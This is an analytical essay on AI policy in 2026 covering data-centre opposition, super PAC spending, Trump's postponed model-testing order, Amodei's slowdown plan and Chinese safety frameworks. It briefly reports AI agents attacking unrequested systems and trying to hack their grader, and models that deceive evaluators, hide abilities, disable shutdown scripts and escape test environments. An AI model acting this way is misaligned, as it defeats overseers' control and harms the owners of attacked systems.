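AI companies need large data centres, and by 2026 many Americans objected to them because of electricity prices, water use and noise. Some of the industry's allies blamed this opposition on Chinese propaganda. The chief executive of the American Edge Project, the Meta-funded group that had fought the antitrust bills, wrote in the spring that Beijing could not "out-build us" and was therefore "trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". He cited an article about Chinese state media in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site.

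Chinese state media have criticised American data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, cites an October 2025 video in which China's state broadcaster blamed "energy-hungry" data centres for rising energy prices. The Washington Examiner's *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* fairly accuses China of hypocrisy, since China is on course to nearly double its own data-centre capacity to 60 gigawatts by 2030. But the broadcaster published the video under its own name, and the video's existence does not show that it changed any Americans' minds.

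Kevin O'Leary, a television personality investing in a huge data centre in Utah, claimed that two local groups were working for the Chinese government. The groups denied it. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story, found that evidence for a coordinated Chinese campaign "remains thin" and that many of the theory's wealthy promoters had money in AI. O'Leary later agreed to cut his project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

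The theory also reached the federal government. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said places trying to build data centres were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda, and that Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the White House and the FBI.

Some of the supporting examples did not involve China. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers run from Bangladesh, and a post about the cost of data centres by a user in Poland. Foreigners may post about American controversies just to attract clicks. Some of the posts were based on real events, including one that drew on *New York Times* reporting.

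Samm Sacks of New America thought Chinese state media were probably "riding that wave" of American anger. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told NPR that the people talking about data centres were "real people with real passions". He could not rule out that China was quietly paying influencers to oppose data centres, but saw no need for it to. *WIRED* had reported a month earlier that an American group was paying influencers to promote the other side.

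### Senator Sanders's panel with Chinese scientists

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, held a public discussion of the "existential threat" from AI. The speakers included the Chinese scholars Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* cited his plans for the event as a sign that the foreign campaign against data centres had begun to influence him, though inviting two Chinese scholars is poor evidence of that.

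Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", in a post that Domino Theory quotes. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation on AI a dangerous fantasy, according to Pekingnology. Sanders replied that if President Trump could meet with Xi, scientists from the two countries could meet too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

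The critics had reason to question Xue's independence. Fox News noted that he chairs a committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry. At the event he called the idea of a US-China race an "inaccurate narrative", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). An adviser to the Chinese government could say this whether or not it was true. But the critics mostly attacked the speakers' nationality and connections, which don't show whether a joint safety standard would work. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor on the same panel, argued that harm to children from chatbots was a reason for regulation whatever China did.

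### The accounts that OpenAI and X found

Better evidence of covert Chinese activity came in June, when OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The report described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that the company had banned. The operators of one group, which OpenAI called the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, wrote their prompts in Chinese, hid their location, and posed online as Americans of various backgrounds. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips claiming that data centres were raising household electricity bills, then posted these on X with links to genuine news stories.

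OpenAI judged that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments. This suggests that some Chinese officials were willing to pay for such posts, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing decided to obstruct American data centres. The operators also used the same accounts to harass Chinese dissidents.

Most of the posts received little or no visible response. OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads. Posts in that category stay on one platform and do not catch on beyond the campaign's own accounts. OpenAI builds data centres and its president helps to fund Leading the Future, so it had good reason to report any large effect it found. This makes its finding of a negligible effect more credible.

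In August, X's safety team said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 (0.1%) had posted on American AI and energy policy. Axios nevertheless titled its story about the discovery *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).

The charge was partly true, because people in China did run fake accounts that criticised American data centres. To show that these accounts drove the opposition, those making the charge would also need evidence that many Americans saw the posts and changed their minds. Even a successful campaign would be weak evidence of Chinese attitudes to AI safety, because a government might try to slow its rival's industry whether or not it feared AI accidents.

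### Spending on both sides

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by 6 November super PACs on the industry's side had spent $27.9 million on the elections, while those favouring stronger rules had spent $44.4 million. The size of Leading the Future's funds therefore did not indicate which side would spend more on candidates. The group still had just over $20 million when the elections ended.

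Its main opponent was Public First, a network with close links to Anthropic. Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations to the nonprofit for election campaigns. Public First presented itself as an opponent of "Big Tech", although Anthropic, its only disclosed corporate donor, was worth $380 billion.

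The two networks fought hardest in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters wanted light regulation. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Bores's defeat.

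After that, the networks became cautious. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

### How the candidates did

Leading the Future made its largest bet in a competitive general election on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two committees linked to the group spent $4.8 million on her, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

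The table combines the results that Gage and Sataua give for the two networks' candidates. It leaves out Leading the Future's many safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. In the table, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. The networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district. Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future there, but the Republican it backed lost to the Democratic incumbent. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53.

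The same caution applies to two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which tried to make AI industry money a political liability. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, but this counts the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans.

Overall win rates are even less informative, because a group that mostly supports likely winners will have a good record even if its money changes nothing. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which was a model for Leading the Future. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

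### What voters said about AI

In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects and did not mention competition with China. The answers do not show whether these voters wanted AI to develop faster or slower.

Voters faced a more definite question in the local ballots on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of 41 across ten states. The votes took place where a dispute had already started, so the results probably overstate national opposition. Almost 20 of them were in Ohio, one of three states where Build American AI had begun a data-centre campaign at the end of August. The campaign's message was that America should build what it needed "to lead the world in AI" while protecting families and the environment.

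These voters may still have wanted America to stay ahead of China, as American Edge's earlier polling would suggest. To measure what the China argument added, researchers would need to show some voters an advertisement that mentioned China and others the same advertisement without the mention, then compare their answers.

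## The postponed executive order and the slowdown debate of 2026

During the 2026 election campaign, President Trump twice cited competition with China as a reason not to restrain AI companies. In May he postponed an order that would have invited companies to submit new models for government testing before release. In September he rejected a call from the heads of the companies to slow down.

### The order of 21 May

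Officials began work on the order after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited who could use it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the order would have let AI companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI were in favour. Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues at Reuters report that Trump also planned to have the government use advanced models to strengthen its own cyber defences and those of banks and hospitals.

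Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May, and some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington when he postponed it. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had all spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Zuckerberg's Meta and Musk's xAI both build advanced models. Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, but he attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. *Politico*, which Kahn cites, reported that Sacks later told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licence and slow down releases, and that a future administration could easily make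 it compulsory.

### Justification and cause

Trump cited the US lead over China as his reason for postponing the order, but a person familiar with the decision told Axios that the main reason was that he "just hates regulation". If so, he would probably have postponed it even if China had no AI industry.

The anonymous source clearly disliked the order, calling it "just something doomers wanted". But the account is somewhat more credible because an opponent of the order had no obvious reason to play down a national security motive, which sounds better than a dislike of regulation.

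Other objections to the order did not depend on China either. An industry source asked Axios why the Treasury would lead on security flaws in AI models, when other agencies usually did that work. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were competing to run the tests. Freifeld and colleagues report that industry advocates feared the order would hurt profits if it slowed new models or forced companies to change them.

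Public opinion probably did not cause the postponement. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 percent wanted the government to test models before release. More than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, had asked the president that week to go further and require government approval.

Even so, fear of China and dislike of regulation are hard to separate completely. Kahn writes that Sacks believes the United States is in a potentially existential race with China and that regulation would make it fall behind, so Sacks may dislike regulation partly because of China. But Kahn adds that Sacks also thinks regulation harms American companies and delays the benefits of AI. Either belief would be reason enough to oppose the order.

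A 90-day wait is more than ten times the eight-day delay estimated above for a company complying with a law like SB 53. But a company could have kept training its next model while the agencies tested the finished one, so the wait would have delayed sales more than research. Companies could also have declined to take part. Trump objected to anything that might slow America down, whatever China did about safety. He did not say that China would refuse to test its own models.

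### What became of the order

In June Trump signed another executive order, which let companies choose whether to have the government review their new models, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The postponed order would have given them the same choice. If voluntary review threatened the American lead in May, it should also have threatened it in June, unless the details had changed enough to matter.

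On 10 June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Trump's order should go further and make testing mandatory, and that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

That same month, the administration banned two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to rely on export control law because no federal law dealt specifically with AI safety. So the administration was willing to hold back a leading American company over a danger it took seriously, despite the race with China.

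### Amodei's call to slow down

Support for a slowdown grew inside AI companies over the summer. In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI might kill everyone.

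In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

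He did not propose to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
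3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with attention to how each side could verify that the other was complying.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of its rivals.

Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support. Musk's agreement is striking because Kahn names him among those who had lobbied against voluntary testing in May. The summer's incidents may have changed his mind, but he could also agree with an essay without giving anything up.

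### What Amodei said about China

Amodei made the recklessness claim more directly than Trump did. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

The rest of his essay makes that contrast hard to accept. He wrote it because an American company's agents had behaved in ways nobody intended, and he acknowledged similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic's 2025 tests of DeepSeek's R1 model found weak safeguards, but they concerned users asking for help with weapons, not AI acting against its developers' wishes.

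Amodei concluded that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed any further. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

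The request about chips would benefit Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, but it also follows from the plan. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead were six months, slowing down without China would gain only six months. To gain more, the United States would need either a longer lead, which chip controls might provide, or China's agreement to slow down too.

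Pursuing one of these may make the other harder. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. If he is right, China might refuse to slow down while American chip controls stayed in place simply because it did not want to stay behind, so its refusal would be poor evidence that it did not fear AI accidents.

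Hyams (2026), a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, doubts in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* that a slower America would lose its lead at all. He argues that Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and advance largely by distilling American models. He thinks they would probably slow down if American companies did. In that case, democracies could slow down by more than their current lead without falling behind. But Kyle Chan testified that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, which suggests that Chinese companies would slow down less than American ones.

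How one measures the lead also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at about ten times China's, a much more comfortable margin than a few months' lead in model quality. Bauschard adds that one country might have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories and vehicles.

Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI might escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. But Amodei presented these as alternatives. He wrote that Chinese developers would risk losing control of AI, and that even if they kept control, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily.

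### The replies from Trump, Johnson and Bessent

Trump answered Amodei the next day, at his golf resort in Ireland. He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen". On 14 September he called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference.

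Trump did not claim that China would refuse to slow down, and his argument did not depend on that claim. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to slow down, even if China agrees to.

Speaker Mike Johnson took the danger more seriously. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and a meeting with industry leaders, but said losing America's edge over China would be a national security threat. His remark to Jake Tapper also implied that China would carry on regardless.

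Before Amodei published, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world, a view Amodei cited with approval. Bessent's claim is about the consequences of losing and leaves open whether China would slow down.

| Speaker | Would China refuse to slow down? | Must the United States stay ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May and September | He did not say | Yes |
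| Johnson | He implied that it would | Yes |
| Bessent, as Amodei cited him | He did not say | He implied it, since a Chinese lead would be a grave danger |
| Amodei | Yes, without a deal that others could verify | Yes |

Amodei therefore agreed with the administration that the United States should stay ahead, but they disagreed about whether AI itself was dangerous enough to justify giving up some of its lead.

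Commentators attacked Amodei from opposite directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, while Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and noted that he had told CBS he had "a hawkish position on China". Leavy's title fits the plan badly, since Amodei wanted tighter chip controls and a slowdown no longer than the American lead, and China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony".

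### The Trump-Xi summit and the voluntary accord

Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington on 25 September. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted beforehand that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026) and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name reflected the leaders' decision, reported by the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The dialogue was to cover both risks and benefits (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident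 channel*, 2026).

Trump and Xi reached no binding agreement on AI at their summit. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

The incident channel resembles the talks on military accidents that the National Security Commission on AI proposed in 2021. China's agreement to the channel suggests that Chinese leaders think some AI accidents are worth discussing. The agreement is weak evidence that they would slow development, because a government gives up very little by joining such a channel.

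About a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In this case the American president was also an obstacle to a joint slowdown, although people who say that China would not slow down usually treat China as the obstacle.

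According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the accord encouraged steps similar to his plan for evaluators inside companies. Because it was voluntary, a company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord. Trump's willingness to announce it is hard to reconcile with his reason for postponing another voluntary arrangement in May.

### The talks in Shenzhen and Amodei's condition for a pause

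Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Both sides could keep the agreement and still develop AI as fast as before.

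In his November essay, Amodei praised the incident channel and proposed an American law that would require testing and evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI could improve itself. He still wanted to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

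According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), Anthropic's CEO was saying by 7 December that he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Someone who sincerely feared a one-sided pause would set this condition, but so would someone who wanted to appear to favour a pause while expecting it never to happen.

### Whether a slower pace would serve the companies

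Anthropic and OpenAI had both used the race narrative before they asked for a slower pace. OpenAI tied China to nearly all its requests to the White House in 2025. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic and complained that the Biden administration had not done enough to extend America's lead. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic insisted that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

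Amodei kept to this narrative in September, promising that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". His essay mentioned China while asking for regulation, which is evidence against the simplest suspicion about AI companies, that they mention China only to avoid regulation. The request could still be self-interested, since a company can also profit from regulation.

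Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic". The company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it already did much of the testing it wanted the law to require of others. Karpf believes Amodei is genuinely concerned but "not worried enough to delay going public". Delaying the share sale would have been a costly signal of that concern. But going ahead is not strong evidence of insincerity, because Amodei thinks a leading company can do the most to raise the industry's standards, and staying in the lead is expensive.

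Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company would stay independent. He argues that they would share Anthropic's interests if its investors paid them well, and would eventually apply for jobs there if they earned much less than the staff around them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks because the government requires it. Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators too, and in November he included them in his proposed law. That partly answers the objection but doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators.

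Sacks suspected Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. He also said that AI companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He advised a company frightened by its own models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This advice fits poorly with the China argument, because if Chinese companies gain when American ones slow down, they gain just as much when the slowdown is voluntary. Sacks could reply that other American companies would keep the lead. But then a cautious company would lose its place to a less cautious one, which is the pressure *Pacing the Frontier* described.

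Trump was suspicious for a different reason. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". But if Amodei's proposals would bankrupt Anthropic, his support for them would be good evidence that he was sincere, and Sacks would be wrong to think they would protect the company from its rivals.

Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, which suggests that a reputation for caution also helps the company recruit. Anthropic had more reason than usual to protect that reputation after a researcher publicly resigned over the dangers of AI.

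Opponents of a slowdown had interests too. Huang, who dismissed the risks as overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used to develop AI, and Amodei wanted to stop it from selling powerful chips to China. Hyams calls the argument that America must race China "a self-serving con", and notes that the administration making it had reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. An administration that put beating China above everything else would have reason to refuse those sales, though some of their defenders say they secure American dominance. Hyams is on the board of Guardrails Alliance, one of the groups that campaigned against candidates backed by the AI industry.

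In September, Anthropic promised to let outsiders examine its work regardless of what its competitors did, but any slowdown was to depend on them. Slowing down alone would have given better evidence of how much it feared an accident, though it would also have risked the lead that Amodei says helps it influence the rest of the industry.

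## What Chinese safety commitments and conduct show

Amodei wrote, and Johnson implied, that China would not slow down voluntarily. Many people inside AI companies assume the same. Introducing the episode *Chinese AI*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recalls technical staff at leading developers arguing from premises such as "China doesn't care about AI safety". Chinese leaders, regulators, companies and scientists have now done enough about AI safety to test that premise, though they might have done much of it for other reasons.

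### Would an indifferent government do the same?

The way to judge a safety measure is to ask whether someone indifferent to catastrophe would have taken it too, and what it would have cost them. In terms of probability:

odds after = odds before × P(measure if the actor cares) / P(measure if the actor is indifferent)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Chinese leaders take AI catastrophe seriously. (All the numbers here are invented.) A government that cared would sign an international declaration 95 times in 100, and one that didn't care but wanted a seat at the table would sign 90 times in 100. A signature should therefore raise the observer's estimate only to 51 percent. Holding back a powerful model for months of safety tests would be stronger evidence. If a government that cared would do this 30 times in 100 and an indifferent one 3 times in 100, seeing it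 should raise the estimate from 50 percent to 91. Not seeing it should lower the estimate only to 42 percent, because most governments that cared wouldn't have gone that far either. The absence of actions like this from China therefore supports the recklessness claim, but only weakly.

An expensive measure doesn't by itself show that China is concerned about AI safety, because it may have another purpose. Censoring chatbots costs Chinese companies a good deal, but the government would require it even if it had never thought about AI accidents.

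The table applies the test to the main Chinese commitments and rules.

| Measure | What it requires | Can outsiders see compliance? | Would an indifferent actor do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Nothing specific | There is nothing to check | Yes, signing was free |
| Xi's remarks to the Politburo and in public, 2026 | Nothing directly, though officials treat them as guidance | Only through later rules | Probably |
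| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Nothing binding on any country | No | Yes |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (one Chinese signatory at first) | A published plan for handling severe risks, and no development or release of models whose risks stay above set thresholds | Yes for the plan, mostly not for the rest | It would sign, but might not publish |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | Safety teams and testing | Mostly not | Yes |
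| National AI safety framework, 2024, revised in 2025 and 2026 | Nothing binding | No | Yes, while it stays voluntary |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory framework, 2025 | A halt if a model crosses a "red line" | Partly, through published tests | Less likely, since testing takes money and staff |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, 2025 | Nothing from companies | Its events are public | Yes |
| Filing of generative AI services, since 2023 | A security assessment before public launch | Yes, regulators list approved services | Yes, to control political content |
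| Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | Better risk monitoring by the state | Not yet | Yes |

Most of these measures are weak evidence that the Chinese government is worried about AI risk, because an indifferent government might adopt them too. The same is true of most American commitments, so the details of the commitments matter more than the number of documents.

### What Xi Jinping has said

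In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi warned of "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that this was his first known reference to that risk in connection with AI. He had raised a similar alarm in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. Arcesati does not think the speech shows that Chinese leaders worry about alignment as Western researchers understand it. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

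In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, points out that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches, or mention it in a single phrase alongside other subjects. She thinks they considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and took more interest as those models approached the frontier. She also sees a diplomatic motive, since a country that wants to lead the world on AI has to address other countries' fears.

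The January session was for the Politburo, so Xi's remarks on safety there were less likely to be meant to impress foreigners. Team B would have counted remarks to Party officials as sincere, though the later interviews with Soviet officers suggest that this was a mistake. Xi's remarks deserve some weight mainly because Chinese officials act on them. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Those changes would be much better evidence than the speech. Schaefer also notes that Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI, which makes such rules harder to enforce.

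### The national framework and the security minister's essay

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, a Chinese standards committee published a document covering both dangers he had named. The committee, TC260, writes national cybersecurity standards and worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. It had issued earlier versions in 2024 and 2025, so the new one was probably not a response to Amodei.

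TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that humans might be unable to foresee or control its speed and direction. The framework lists ways models can depart from their developers' expectations, including deceiving evaluators, hiding their abilities and refusing instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of others that broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems to get better scores. The last example closely resembles the incident that alarmed Amodei.

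A government that ignored AI safety would be unlikely to have its standards body write this document. But the document also makes promoting innovation its first priority and lists foreign export controls among the risks to the AI supply chain. It calls for research into common guidelines on catastrophic risk, which suggests that none exist yet.

The framework is voluntary. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on a Chinese-language news site, law scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise considered the previous version non-binding but thought it might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. That version introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. If regulators attach duties to the top levels,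 the framework will begin to constrain companies.

A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, describes a new working group on AI safety standards under Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the guest calls one of China's more safety-minded organisations. When the guest asked people involved in Chinese policy about these risks in September 2025, they told him that safety was on the agenda but that "we don't know what we think about it", which suggests indecision rather than recklessness or a commitment to caution.

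The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, has different priorities. On 13 September its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay that warned of six principal risks, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Chen put political security first, and feared that hostile forces would use fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that he did not mention human extinction. Chen calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement" in the translation Cowhig posted on his translation blog (*2026*, 2026).

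Chen's remedy was stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and better monitoring of risks. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) points out that he did not propose slowing down. SCSP, a think tank Eric Schmidt helped found, has reason to stress competition with China, yet it acknowledges that Chinese policy addresses the risk of losing control of AI. It describes the main Chinese debate as control versus speed. The security ministry and the CAC mostly push for control, while the planning commission and the industry ministry push for speed. The government wants more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

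These targets show that China is in a hurry to use AI, but they don't show how fast its companies will build more powerful models, which matters more for the dangers described in Amodei's essay.

There is also a less alarming explanation for the lack of strict rules on catastrophe. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. (Concordia AI is a Beijing consultancy that promotes AI safety, so it may be inclined to notice Chinese interest in the subject.) Someone who thinks a disaster is decades away can be sincerely worried about it and still oppose spending much on prevention now. If that is the official view, better evidence of danger could change Chinese policy, which it would not do if the government did not care.

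### Binding rules are mainly about content

China does regulate its AI companies. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its security and file with the regulator if the service could influence public opinion, a condition that most chatbots meet in practice. The United States has no equivalent general requirement.

But the assessment does little to test for catastrophic risks. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for. The first group is violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, and the others cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. Loss of control over the model is not on the list. A chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. A company that wanted to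 pass would focus on political questions.

The filing rules also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public. A laboratory could therefore use a powerful model internally to design its successor without filing anything, although both Amodei and TC260's drafters warn about this process.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to what Chinese officials mean by safety, and that parts of this approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. If "safe" means that a model will not criticise the Party, a long list of safety rules is poor evidence of concern about accidents. The Chinese word *anquan* also causes confusion because it means both safety and security.

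Regulators enforce their existing rules. In April 2026 the CAC penalised three ByteDance apps, including the video editor CapCut, for failing to label AI-generated content properly, according to an online digest, Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026). Other rules take customers away from companies, such as the ban on AI partners for children reported in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Beijing is willing to restrain AI companies over harms it takes seriously, as it was with Ant and Alibaba, but these harms are social and political.

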